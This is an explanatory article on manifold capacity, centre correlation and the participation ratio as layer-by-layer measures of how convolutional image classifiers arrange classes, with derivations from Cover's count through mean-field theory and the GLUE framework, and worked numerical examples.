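# Manifold capacity, centre correlation and participation ratio as measures of what convolutional networks learn

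## What are these measures meant to reveal about an image classifier?

Manifold capacity, centre correlation and the participation ratio measure how a neural network arranges images internally. Researchers apply them mainly to convolutional networks, the type behind most image classifiers of the 2010s, and compute them one layer at a time, from the pixels to the last layer before the label. They describe the stages leading up to the label, which accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly, does not measure. Manifold capacity measures how many classes a simple readout could tell apart using the activity of one layer, relative to the number of neurons in it. Centre correlation measures how closely the average activity for different classes points in the same direction, and the participation ratio measures how many directions the activity spreads over.

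*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) describes a gap in earlier work that such measures are meant to fill. Some researchers had measured the shape of a layer's activity, such as its curvature or dimension, without knowing how shape relates to classification. Others had trained classifiers on single layers and recorded their performance, but could not explain why it rose or fell. Manifold capacity connects the two approaches because it is a measure of performance that a theory derives from shape.

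### The parts of a convolutional network

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour photograph. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a map, with high values where the image contains the pattern that matches the filter, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each layer has many filters and produces a map for each one. A filter's weights are the same at every position, so when an object moves across the image, the values it produces in the maps mostly move with it.

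A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a map, which shrinks the map and discards some information about exact position. Several rounds of these operations are followed by fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. A neuron here means a single output number, so each position in each map of a convolutional layer counts as one. The final layer computes one weighted sum per class, and the class with the largest sum is the network's answer. Training adjusts all the weights on labelled images until these answers are mostly right.

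Much of the evidence on manifold geometry comes from three older network designs. AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. VGG-16 follows the same plan but has thirteen convolutional layers. Residual networks, or ResNets, are deeper, commonly with 50 layers, and contain connections that skip a few layers at a time, so that each block of layers adds a correction to its own input. The standard versions of all three were trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

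### From an image to a cloud of points

In a layer with N neurons, each image produces N numbers, called its activation vector. These can be used as the coordinates of a point. With two neurons, the point could be plotted on paper. The last hidden layer of AlexNet has 4,096 neurons, so each photograph is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, called the layer's activation space.

Vision scientists had long described the eye's signals in the same way. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) described a space with about a million axes, one for each ganglion cell that carries signals out of the retina. A single glimpse of a face is one point in this space. As the face turns from left to right, the point moves along a curve. If the face can also tilt up and down, the possible points form a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox called the object's manifold.

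For an image classifier the variation is usually wider, because a class contains many different objects. The photographs in one ImageNet class show different animals against different backgrounds, and no smooth change of pose leads from one photograph to the next. Cohen and colleagues therefore studied both "point-cloud" manifolds, formed from the photographs of a class, and smooth manifolds, made by shifting or shearing a single image in small steps. A single unchanging image can also produce a cloud if the network has random noise in its layers. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), which studies such networks, calls this cloud an "exemplar manifold" and the cloud of a whole class a "class manifold".

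All these uses of the word "manifold" are loose. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat and Euclidean near each of its points, as the surface of a sphere does. Chung and Abbott (2021) pointed out in *Neural population geometry* that neural data often don't meet this definition because they are noisy and sparsely sampled. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) similarly notes that what machine learning calls a manifold need not be smooth or even have the same dimension everywhere.

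This looseness matters little for separation. If every point of a cloud lies on one side of a flat boundary, so does everything between those points. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, could therefore work with each manifold's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. Fifty scattered points have a convex hull, just as a smooth surface does. The looseness matters more when a dimension is read as the number of independent causes of variation, such as pose and lighting. An object that rotates about one axis traces a one-dimensional curve, but the curve may bend through many directions of activation space. Methods that find flat subspaces count those directions, and Chung and Abbott noted that finding the curve itself generally takes a nonlinear method.

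### Untangling, and why the readout is linear

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's output by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a hyperplane, which is a line for two neurons, a plane for three, and a flat boundary of N − 1 dimensions for N neurons. Two clouds are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold puts them entirely on opposite sides of the hyperplane.

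DiCarlo and Cox built their account of vision on this test. They took computer models of two faces, Joe and Sam, and generated images of 120 by 120 pixels with mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting. In the resulting space of 14,400 dimensions, the two manifolds wind around each other like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The manifolds never cross, so the pixels contain enough information to tell which face is present, but in a format that DiCarlo and Cox called tangled. They argued that successive stages of the visual system untangle the manifolds until a hyperplane can divide them. In *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) stressed that no stage can create information about identity that its input lacked, and that a stage can only make the information already there available to a weighted sum.

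Researchers want a numerical test of untangling because pictures are a poor guide to whether it has happened. DiCarlo and Cox drew five flat manifolds in seven dimensions and projected them into three. Some of them look impossible to separate from one viewpoint, but a plane divides them cleanly when they are seen from another.

That test should be linear because a more flexible classifier could do the untangling itself, and its success would then reveal little about the layer that supplied its input. In monkeys, simple linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the activity of about 200 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the object-recognition pathway, despite changes in the object's position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same classifiers failed on an equally large population from V1, the first visual area of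 the cortex, although the comparison is not quite even because the V1 neurons were simulated. DiCarlo and Cox concluded that the success was due to the representation and not the classifier.

A further reason to test for linear separability is that a convolutional network's last step is a linear readout. If the network labels every image of two classes correctly, a hyperplane must separate those classes in the last hidden layer. Earlier layers have no such readout, so researchers apply the test themselves to find out how far the network has separated the classes by that stage. This separation depends on the network's nonlinear operations. If a hyperplane separates two sets of points after a linear operation, another hyperplane already separated them before it, so convolutions without ReLU or pooling cannot make inseparable classes separable.

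More than two classes can be divided between the two sides of a boundary in several ways. Each division that keeps every class whole is called a dichotomy, and P classes have 2^P of them. Suppose each of four classes is a single point, and the points form the corners of a square in a layer of two neurons. A straight line can produce 14 of the 16 dichotomies, but not the two that group diagonally opposite corners together. Adding a third neuron that lifts one corner out of the plane makes all 16 possible. If the points then grow into clouds, some dichotomies may become impossible again. Manifold capacity, which reflects both effects, is the largest number of classes per neuron at which a typical random dichotomy is still possible.

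The dichotomies are random so that the result reflects the general arrangement of the classes rather than any single task. But most random groupings are ones that nobody would want to read out, and picking out one class from 1,000 is a very unbalanced dichotomy, for which Chung and colleagues had to work out the capacity separately.

### Variance, and two ways to compress a cloud

A covariance matrix is a standard way to describe a cloud's spread. Suppose four images of one class produce the activation vectors (7, 6), (6, 7), (3, 4) and (4, 3) in a layer of two neurons. The centre of the cloud is (5, 5). Each neuron's variance, the average squared deviation from its mean, is 2.5. The covariance of the two neurons, the average product of their deviations, is 2, which is positive because the neurons tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and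 the covariance in the other two places.

This cloud stretches along the diagonal rather than along either neuron's axis. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the perpendicular directions along which the variation is uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Here the eigenvalues are 4.5 along the rising diagonal and 0.5 across it, so one direction accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. Principal component analysis is the same calculation in any number of dimensions. The participation ratio summarises the eigenvalues as an effective number of directions, which is about 1.2 for this cloud and would be exactly 2 if the two eigenvalues were equal.

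Now suppose that the next layer "compresses" the class. This could mean that it halves every deviation from the centre. The cloud shrinks and the eigenvalues drop to 1.125 and 0.125, but the participation ratio is still 1.2 because their proportions have not changed. It could also mean that the layer presses the cloud onto the diagonal and stretches it a little, so that the eigenvalues become 5 and 0. The total variance is then the same as in the original cloud, but the participation ratio falls to 1 because the cloud now varies along only one direction.

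Manifold radius and manifold dimension measure separate properties. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, describe the radius as a manifold's overall extent relative to the distance between manifold centres, and the dimension as the number of directions the manifold spans. The radius needs to be relative because doubling every activation in a layer doubles the size of every manifold without changing what a hyperplane can separate. Because the radius is relative, a layer can also reduce it by moving the centres further apart, without changing the size or shape of the manifolds.

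Either kind of compression can help a linear readout, and Chung and Abbott observed that large clouds with few directions and small clouds with many can end up equally separable. A rise in capacity therefore does not by itself show whether a layer has shrunk its class clouds or reduced their number of directions. The kind of compression also affects what other information the layer keeps. If visual neurons matched the textbook ideal, each responding to one object and ignoring its pose, every manifold would collapse to a point and all information about pose would be lost. DiCarlo and Cox preferred manifolds that are flattened and lined up with one another, because these are just as easy to separate and a second readout can still recover the object's pose, position or size.

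### Origins

The theory of capacity began in 1965, when Thomas Cover counted the ways a hyperplane can split P points in N dimensions into two groups. His formula implies that, for large numbers of points and dimensions, the chance that a hyperplane can produce a random split drops sharply once P exceeds 2N. Elizabeth Gardner recovered this limit in the late 1980s with methods from statistical physics, which also cover the case where the boundary must keep a set distance from every point. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2015) extended Gardner's calculation to line segments and balls, and two years later Chung and colleagues extended it to manifolds of any shape. They assumed that the positions of different manifolds are uncorrelated, which is untrue of real classes. Cohen and colleagues adapted the theory to correlated manifolds and applied it to AlexNet,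 VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The participation ratio came from the physics of disordered materials, where a wave may spread through a whole crystal lattice or stay confined to a few sites. Weaire and Williams computed its inverse in *The Anderson localization problem. I. A new numerical approach* (1977), and *Localization-delocalization transition for disordered cubic harmonic lattices* (2012) uses a participation number to measure how many sites take part in a vibration. In neuroscience, *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky, 2009) applied the formula, without the name, to the variances of simulated neural activity along its principal components, and found that even strongly chaotic activity filled only about 2 per cent of the available dimensions. By 2020, Cohen and colleagues had computed the participation ratio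 for image classifiers alongside their own manifold dimension.

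## How is manifold capacity defined, and what determines it?

Manifold capacity extends Cover's result about single points, which counts the dichotomies of P points in N dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can produce. This count doesn't depend on where the points are, provided they are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. Randomly placed points almost always meet this condition.

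### Cover's count

The count builds up one point at a time. Take any dichotomy that a hyperplane can produce on the first P points. When another point arrives, it falls on one side or the other, so the dichotomy survives in at least one version. It survives in two versions if some hyperplane that produces it can also pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. A hyperplane that must pass through a given point has one dimension fewer in which to move. The number of dichotomies that split in two is therefore the count for P points in N − 1 dimensions, and C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1). Solving this gives

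C(P, N) = 2 × [B(P − 1, 0) + B(P − 1, 1) + … + B(P − 1, N − 1)],

where B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

The same formula applies to a readout with a threshold if the threshold is treated as the weight of one extra neuron whose output is always 1. In the earlier example of four classes at the corners of a square, P = 4 and N = 3, and the formula gives the same 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 dichotomies. One extra dimension makes no visible difference in a layer with thousands of neurons, so the theory of capacity omits the threshold.

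Dividing the count by 2^P gives the chance that a random dichotomy is separable. This equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which explains why it falls abruptly as P increases past 2N. The chance is exactly one half at P = 2N. For N = 1,000, it is about 99 per cent with 1,900 points and about 1.5 per cent with 2,100. As N grows, the drop becomes a step at P/N = 2, and this critical ratio is the capacity for points.

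### Three limits for manifolds

When each of the P points is replaced by an object manifold, capacity is still the critical value of P/N, but it now depends on the manifolds' size and shape. Chung and colleagues found upper and lower bounds for it by taking the size to its two extremes.

If every manifold shrinks to its centre, the problem is Cover's again and the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each manifold has D axes of variation and extends along all of them without end. A hyperplane that is not parallel to such a manifold must cut through it somewhere. The readout's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane, must therefore be perpendicular to all D axes of all P manifolds. That uses up PD of the N dimensions. In the N − PD dimensions that remain, each manifold looks like a single point, and Cover's result requires P = 2(N − PD). Rearranging gives

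P/N = 2/(1 + 2D) = 1/(D + ½).

The number of manifolds that a hyperplane can separate grows in proportion to N, even though the manifolds contain infinitely many points. For D = 40, capacity could be anywhere between the two extremes of about 0.025 and 2.

A separate limit applies to classes with no structure, where each class consists of M points scattered at random, with no more in common than points from different classes. Requiring all M points in a class to fall on the same side does not make the points harder to separate, because reflecting a random point through the origin reverses the side on which it must fall and leaves it just as random. Every labelling of the points is therefore equally likely to be separable, and Cover's result applies to all MP points at once. The critical condition is MP = 2N, so the capacity is 2/M.

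With M = 50 sampled images per class, 2/M is 0.04. A measured capacity close to that value is no evidence that the layer groups images by class, since assigning images to classes at random would give about the same capacity. This makes 2/M a practical floor, but not a strict minimum, because 50 points span up to 49 axes and the limit for infinitely large manifolds is then 1/49.5, or about 0.02. The floor also falls as M rises, so a capacity is hard to interpret without the number of images per class.

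### The mean-field formula

Chung and colleagues found the capacity of manifolds between these limits by assuming that the manifolds lie in random directions relative to one another, that the labels are random, and that N and P are very large while D stays fixed. Under these assumptions, studying one manifold is enough, with random noise representing the combined influence of all the others, which physicists call a mean-field approach.

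The manifold needs D + 1 coordinates, one for each axis of variation and one for the direction from the origin to its centre. With lengths scaled so that the centre is at distance 1, every point has the form S = (s, 1), where s is its deviation from the centre. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Draw a random vector T of D + 1 independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the vector V closest to T that satisfies V · S ≥ 0 for every point S of the manifold. This is the requirement that the whole manifold lies on its assigned side.
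3. Record the squared distance F(T) = ‖V − T‖².
4. Average F(T) over many draws. The average is 1/α, where α is the capacity.

Since α is the critical P/N, its inverse is a number of neurons per class. F(T) can be read as the number of neurons needed to get one more class onto the correct side. If T already satisfies the constraint, F(T) is zero.

Chung and colleagues derived this with the replica method, a long calculation from the physics of disordered materials. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (Clark and Sompolinsky, 2024) gives a shorter derivation. It considers the weight vector that separates the classes with its hyperplane as far as possible from the nearest points. This vector is a weighted sum of one point from the convex hull of each manifold, where each weight is the manifold's label times a non-negative number. When the vector is multiplied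 by one manifold's label, its components along that manifold's D + 1 coordinates are V = T + λS̃. The term λS̃ comes from the manifold's own point S̃, with weight λ. The term T is Gaussian because it is the sum of many small contributions from manifolds in unrelated directions.

The squared length of the weight vector is the sum of the squared lengths of these P contributions. Scaling the vector so that its squared length is N gives N = P × ⟨‖λS̃‖²⟩, where the angle brackets denote an average. Dividing by P gives N/P = ⟨‖V − T‖²⟩, which is the formula above. This argument treats the points S̃ as independent of the manifolds' positions, although they depend on those positions. Clark and Sompolinsky repeated the calculation with this dependence included and found that it only rescales all the λ by a common factor, which cancels out of the capacity.

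### Anchor points

The point S̃ is the manifold's anchor point. If each manifold were replaced by its anchor point, the best separating hyperplane would not change. An anchor point is a generalised support vector. It moves when the other manifolds change position or label, and in the formula it depends on T.

A line segment is the simplest case. It has one axis of variation, and its points are (s, 1) with s between −R and R. Take R = 1 and consider three draws of T:

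- For T = (1, 2), both ends of the segment are already on the correct side. V equals T, λ is 0, and the cost is 0.
- For T = (1, 0.5), the end at (−1, 1) is on the wrong side, because the product of the two vectors is −0.5. The closest permitted vector is V = (0.75, 0.75). The anchor point is that end of the segment, with λ = 0.25, and the cost is 0.125.
- For T = (1, −2), the whole segment is on the wrong side, and the closest permitted vector is V = (0, 0). The anchor point is (−0.5, 1), in the interior of the segment, with λ = 2. The cost is 5.

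Chung and colleagues call these cases interior, touching and fully supporting. In the last case, the whole manifold lies in the hyperplane. A manifold with flat faces, such as the convex hull of 50 activation vectors, can also rest against the hyperplane along an edge or a face. Its anchor point is then a weighted average of several images' activation vectors and need not match the vector of any single image.

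Averaging over all draws gives 1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R for the segment, so the capacity is exactly 1 when R = 1. This matches the limit for unstructured classes, 2/M with M = 2, because the ends of the segment, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), are perpendicular, as two random points in a high-dimensional space would be.

The other limits follow in the same way. For a single point, T is one number and V must be at least 0. The squared distance from T to the nearest allowed V is T² when T is negative and 0 otherwise. This averages to ½, so the capacity is 2. For an infinitely large manifold, V must be 0 along each of the D axes. Each axis adds an average squared distance of 1 to the ½ for the centre, so 1/α = D + ½. For M random points, the points themselves can serve as perpendicular coordinates, and each of the M components of V must be at least 0. Each component adds ½ on average, so the capacity is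 2/M.

### Radius, dimension and the capacity of balls

Chung and colleagues used the anchor points to define two measures of shape. Write t for the part of T that lies along the manifold's D axes and s̃ for the anchor point's deviation from the centre. The manifold radius R is the root-mean-square length of s̃:

R² = ⟨‖s̃‖²⟩.

The manifold dimension is the average squared component of t in the direction of s̃:

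D = ⟨(t · s̃/‖s̃‖)²⟩.

From here on, D means this quantity, which can be much smaller than the number of axes the manifold spans. For a ball that touches the hyperplane, s̃ always points opposite to t, so the component is the full length of t, and the average square of that length is the number of axes. For a manifold that is long in a few directions and thin in the rest, the anchor points gather near the ends of the long axes, and only the part of t along those axes contributes much to D.

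An irregular manifold has no natural centre, so Chung and colleagues used the Steiner point, the average position at which a plane approaching from a random direction first touches the manifold. They measured lengths in units of the distance from the origin to this centre, so R is a ratio of variation to signal. A radius of 1 means a typical anchor point is as far from the centre as the centre is from the origin.

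Both the manifold radius R and the manifold dimension D depend on a manifold's size as well as its shape. Chung and colleagues took an ellipsoid with 200 axes, 10 of them ten times as long as the other 190, and changed its overall size. While the long axes had a radius below about 0.3, the dimension stayed near 14, close to the number of long axes. As the ellipsoid grew, the dimension rose towards 200. A hyperplane can avoid a small ellipsoid by taking account of only its long axes, but if the ellipsoid is very large, the weight vector must be perpendicular to the short axes too. In simulations with five repetitions of 50 random dichotomies each, the measured capacities agreed well with the mean-field formula at every size. They also agreed with the capacity of a ball with the same R and D.

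The ball matters because it can stand in for other shapes. Chung and colleagues showed that a manifold with large D has nearly the same capacity as a ball with the same radius and dimension, and found that D of about 5 is already enough. For a ball, the cost F depends only on the length of t and on t₀, the component of T along the centre:

- F = 0 if t₀ ≥ R‖t‖;
- F = (R‖t‖ − t₀)²/(1 + R²) if t₀ lies between −‖t‖/R and R‖t‖;
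- F = ‖t‖² + t₀² if t₀ ≤ −‖t‖/R.

The capacity of balls is the inverse of the average of F over random t and t₀. When D is large and R is near 1, almost every draw falls in the middle case. The average of ‖t‖² is D and the average of t₀² is 1, so a class costs about (1 + R²D)/(1 + R²) neurons. Dropping the 1 in the numerator, which is small beside R²D, leaves the approximation that most papers quote:

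α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

With D = 40 and R = 1, this gives 2/40 = 0.05. If a later layer has D = 20 and R = 0.8, it gives 2.56/20, or about 0.13. Halving the dimension doubles the result, while the smaller radius multiplies it by only 1.28. If R fell to 0.5 instead, the numerator would rise from 2 to 5, and the radius would contribute more than the dimension, a factor of 2.5 compared with 2.

The approximation fails when manifolds are small, as these values show:

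| D | R | (1 + 1/R²)/D | Full ball formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 1.05 |

The value of 5.05 is impossible, because no manifold can have a higher capacity than a point. The capacity of small manifolds depends on R√D, the typical distance by which a manifold extends from its centre towards the hyperplane. Separating small balls is like separating points that must all stay at least that far from the hyperplane, a problem Gardner had already solved. Capacity is close to 2 only when R√D is well below 1, which for a ball with D = 100 means a radius well below 0.1. This is why manifolds that are small relative to their distance from the origin can still have a low capacity.

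### The critical number of neurons

The assumption of random directions fails for real classes. Corrections for correlated manifolds relaxed it, but they still depended on simplified descriptions of how the classes are arranged or on transforming the data first. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) replaced the assumption with a formula that works directly on the measured activation vectors. The framework is called GLUE, after the first words of the title.

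GLUE defines capacity as P/N_crit, where N_crit is the critical number of neurons. To find N_crit, one projects the measured manifolds onto a random n-dimensional subspace and checks whether a hyperplane can still separate them according to a random dichotomy. Separation becomes less likely as n falls, and N_crit is the smallest n for which its probability is at least one half.

The formula for N_crit resembles the earlier one but covers all the classes at once. We draw a dichotomy and a random Gaussian vector t with N components. We then multiply every activation vector on the negative side by −1, so that a separating weight vector must have a non-negative dot product with every vector in the set. All the sums of these vectors with non-negative coefficients form a cone, and the projection of t onto the cone is the point of the cone closest to t. N_crit is the squared length of this projection,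 averaged over t and over dichotomies.

This average acts as a dimension for the cone, and for a flat subspace of k dimensions it equals k. A narrow cone has a low value and leaves many weight vectors that satisfy all the constraints, so even a small random subspace is likely to contain one of them. The formula includes the earlier mean-field theory as a special case. If the classes occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, the squared projection splits into one term per class, each equal to F(T) from the mean-field formula. When classes share directions, the terms no longer separate, and GLUE accounts for the overlap without a model of it.

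Chou and colleagues' formula agreed with simulated capacities on several sets of neural recordings, while the earlier theory often did not. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference between the formula and simulated capacity on the order of 1/N, which is negligible in a layer with thousands of neurons.

The researcher can also choose which dichotomies to average over. In recordings from two monkeys that viewed eight categories of object, Chou and colleagues used only the dichotomies that set one category against the other seven. Capacity rose from the image pixels to V4, an intermediate visual area, and again to the inferior temporal cortex. The rise disappeared when they shuffled the category labels, which shows that it depended on the categories and not on a general change in the activity, such as lower noise.

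### Effective utility

GLUE has its own radius and dimension, which give the same approximation as before, α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, add a third factor that makes the relation exact. They call it effective utility and write it Ψ:

N_crit = P × D/(Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)), or equivalently α = Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)/D.

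Each anchor point is the sum of a centre, which is its average over all draws, and a deviation from that centre. N_crit is the average squared length of t's projection onto the directions of the anchor points. Utility is the fraction of N_crit that comes from the deviations alone, and the rest of N_crit involves the centres.

A ball with D = 40 and R = 1 requires 20.5 neurons, 20 for the variation within the class and 0.5 for its centre. Its utility is 20/20.5, or about 0.98. For the ball with D = 20 and R = 0.1, where the approximation gave an impossible 5.05, utility is about 0.2 and lowers the result to 1.05. As a class shrinks to a point, its utility falls to 0, which exactly offsets the unlimited growth of the factor 1 + 1/R². Low utility therefore suggests that a network has compressed its classes further than separating them required.

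In large image classifiers the correction is usually modest. Chou and colleagues (2026) tabulate values for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the last layer before the readout, utility is between 0.90 and 0.96 and effective dimension is between 8.6 and 13.1, so leaving utility out would overstate these capacities by roughly 5 to 11 per cent. They calculated the values for pairs of classes, with 50 images per class, after transforming the activations to make sure that the classes were separable in the full layer, since N_crit does not exist otherwise.

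### Two versions of radius and dimension

The radius and dimension in GLUE share their names with the 2018 measures and equal them for randomly placed balls, but they can differ considerably for real classes. Chung and colleagues measured each manifold by itself, in its own coordinates. Their dimension describes the variation within one class, and their radius compares that variation with the distance of the class's centre from the origin. Any overlap between classes has to be added to the calculation separately.

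GLUE's effective dimension and radius already account for overlap between classes. GLUE computes the effective dimension by projecting t onto the deviations of all classes together and dividing by P. If two classes vary along the same directions, those directions count once instead of twice, and the dimension falls. The effective radius compares the deviations with the centres of all classes together, so it rises when the centres point in similar directions, even if no manifold changes size. GLUE also defines a manifold's centre as its average anchor point, whereas the 2018 theory uses the Steiner point.

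Chou and colleagues showed the effect in their 2025 paper with artificial clouds whose properties they set. When the clouds were unrelated, the effective radius and dimension followed the true values. They then held the true radius at 1 and the true dimension at 4 while increasing the correlations between clouds. Strong correlation between centres raised the effective radius, and strong correlation between axes lowered the effective dimension.

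A fall in effective dimension from one layer to the next can thus mean that each class has become flatter, or that the classes now vary in the same ways. The 2018 measures separate these explanations more clearly, while the GLUE measures give a more accurate capacity. Values from the two methods are not directly comparable. The GLUE papers also differ slightly in how they calculate the radius. The algorithm in the 2025 paper averages a ratio over draws, while the definition in the 2026 paper takes a ratio of averages.

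### What capacity leaves out

A network's accuracy depends on the dichotomies that separate each class from all the rest. Capacity usually refers to random dichotomies, which put about half of the classes on each side and are harder to separate. Earlier work on single points showed that capacity rises roughly as 1/(f |log f|) when only a small fraction f of the labels is positive. Chung and colleagues found that capacity rises this way for manifolds of radius R only if fR² is much less than 1. For one ImageNet class against 999 others, f is 0.001, so a class with a radius near 1 easily meets this condition. A layer can therefore support good classification even though it cannot separate most random groupings of its classes.

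Capacity is also stricter than accuracy about errors. A few images on the wrong side of a boundary lower accuracy only slightly, but the capacity calculation requires every sampled image to be on the correct side, so a hyperplane that places 99 out of 100 images correctly counts as a failure. A few unusual or mislabelled photographs can therefore enlarge a class's convex hull and lower its capacity without much effect on accuracy. Because the calculation uses only the sampled images, it does not guarantee that the same hyperplane would place new images correctly, which is what test accuracy measures.

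Capacity reflects how many randomly chosen neurons a readout would need to separate the manifolds, not the best decoder that a layer could support. Studies of neural populations use it for the same purpose as work on image classifiers, and *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* distinguishes it from the performance of a decoder with access to all neurons. Two layers may both allow perfect separation when the readout uses every neuron, yet differ in capacity because one would need far fewer neurons to do so.

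Capacity is measured per neuron, so a layer with higher capacity can support fewer classes in total if it has fewer neurons. Suppose a layer with 9,216 neurons has a capacity of 0.05 and a later layer with 4,096 neurons has a capacity of 0.10. A readout could sort about 461 classes into random groups using the first layer, but only about 410 using the second. Both totals are well below the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but the network can still learn to classify ImageNet because that task does not involve random groupings.

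Multiplying capacity by N to get a total assumes that additional classes would have the same shapes as the measured ones and would spread in random directions through the whole activation space. If a layer contained an exact copy of each of its neurons, every manifold would keep its shape apart from a common change of scale, so the capacity would be the same as without the copies. N would double, and so would the calculated total, but a readout could not separate any more classes. Convolutional layers have some of this redundancy, since neighbouring positions in a map often produce similar values. Their totals are therefore likely to be too high, and when the total falls from a convolutional layer to a smaller fully connected one, part of the fall may be due to counting redundant neurons in the convolutional layer.

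## What does the participation ratio count, and is it the dimension that matters for separation?

The dimension D in the capacity formulas comes from anchor points, and finding them takes a separate optimisation for every random draw. The participation ratio needs only a covariance matrix, so researchers often report it as the dimension of a layer. The two numbers agree for small clouds of a certain shape, but in other cases they can differ by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

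### A weighted count of directions

Let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvalues of a cloud's covariance matrix, which are the variances along its perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

PR = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …).

If k eigenvalues have the same value c and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is k²c²/(kc²) = k. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the ratio is less than the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of directions that vary. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a softer count than the rank. For example, if a cloud with ten eigenvalues of 1 gains an eleventh of 0.01, the rank rises from 10 to 11, but the participation ratio rises only from 10 to 10.02.

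The drawback is that small eigenvalues add little to the ratio, even when there are many of them. With one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is 200²/(10,000 + 100), or about 3.96, although 101 directions vary and the hundred small ones together hold half of the variance. If a single direction holds a share p of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/p², so a direction with half the variance limits it to 4. Similarly, if the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the ratio never exceeds 2.5, even with thousands of directions.

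Chun and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is n, the n largest eigenvalues typically explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. In the example with 101 directions, the four largest explain only 51.5 per cent. Another common measure of linear dimension is the number of principal components needed to reach 99 per cent of the variance. That number is 99 for the same cloud, so its reported "linear dimension" could be 4 or 99, depending on the method.

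The ratio can also be calculated from dot products between images, without finding any eigenvalues. After subtracting the mean activation vector from every image's vector,

PR = (average squared length)² / (average squared dot product),

where the second average runs over all ordered pairs of images, including each image with itself. In the earlier example with two neurons and four images, the average squared length is 5 and the average squared dot product is 20.5, which gives 25/20.5, or 1.22. The ratio is high when most images deviate from the mean in nearly perpendicular directions.

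Subtracting the mean matters a great deal in convolutional networks, because ReLU outputs are never negative and the mean activation vector is therefore often long. A cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 20 directions has a participation ratio of 20. If its centre lies 10 units from the origin in a 21st direction and the mean is not subtracted, the offset acts like an extra eigenvalue of 100, and the ratio drops to 120²/10,020, or about 1.4. Chun and colleagues also distinguish centring each neuron across images, the usual choice, from centring each image across neurons, which generally gives a different dimension.

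### Size, rotation and the neuron axes

Capacity depends on a cloud's size, but the participation ratio does not, as the earlier example of halved deviations showed. Reducing the radius of 20-dimensional balls from 1 to 0.1 raises their capacity from about 0.095 to 1.05, while their participation ratio stays at 20.

The participation ratio can be high even when points are tightly clustered. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors about twelve topics and converted the answers into vectors. The answers about time were the most tightly clustered of the twelve within each model, and the third most tightly clustered when all the models were pooled. Yet time ranked among the two most spread-out topics on the participation ratio and a similar measure. Most answers compared time to a river, and the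 small differences that remained pointed in many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used neither measure to judge how concentrated the answers were.

Rotating the whole activation space also leaves the ratio unchanged, since it turns the eigenvectors without affecting the eigenvalues. Rescaling a single neuron does change it. Two uncorrelated neurons with a variance of 1 each have a ratio of 2. If one neuron's output becomes ten times larger, its variance becomes 100 and the ratio falls to 1.02. This rescaling doesn't affect whether a hyperplane can separate two classes in the full layer. In a ReLU network, dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by ten cancels the rescaling exactly, so two networks that compute the same function can have different participation ratios. Standardising every neuron to unit variance removes this ambiguity, but it gives neurons that barely respond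 the same weight as the most active ones.

The ratio is invariant to rotation, so it does not measure how a layer distributes its variation over individual neurons. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measured that property in 170 pretrained vision models, including transformers, on six image datasets. The method randomly divides a model's output features into two halves and computes the cosine distance between every pair of images in each half. It then correlates the two rankings of distances and averages the result over 30 random divisions. A high value, which Raju calls high geometric stability, means that either half of the features gives the same arrangement of images.

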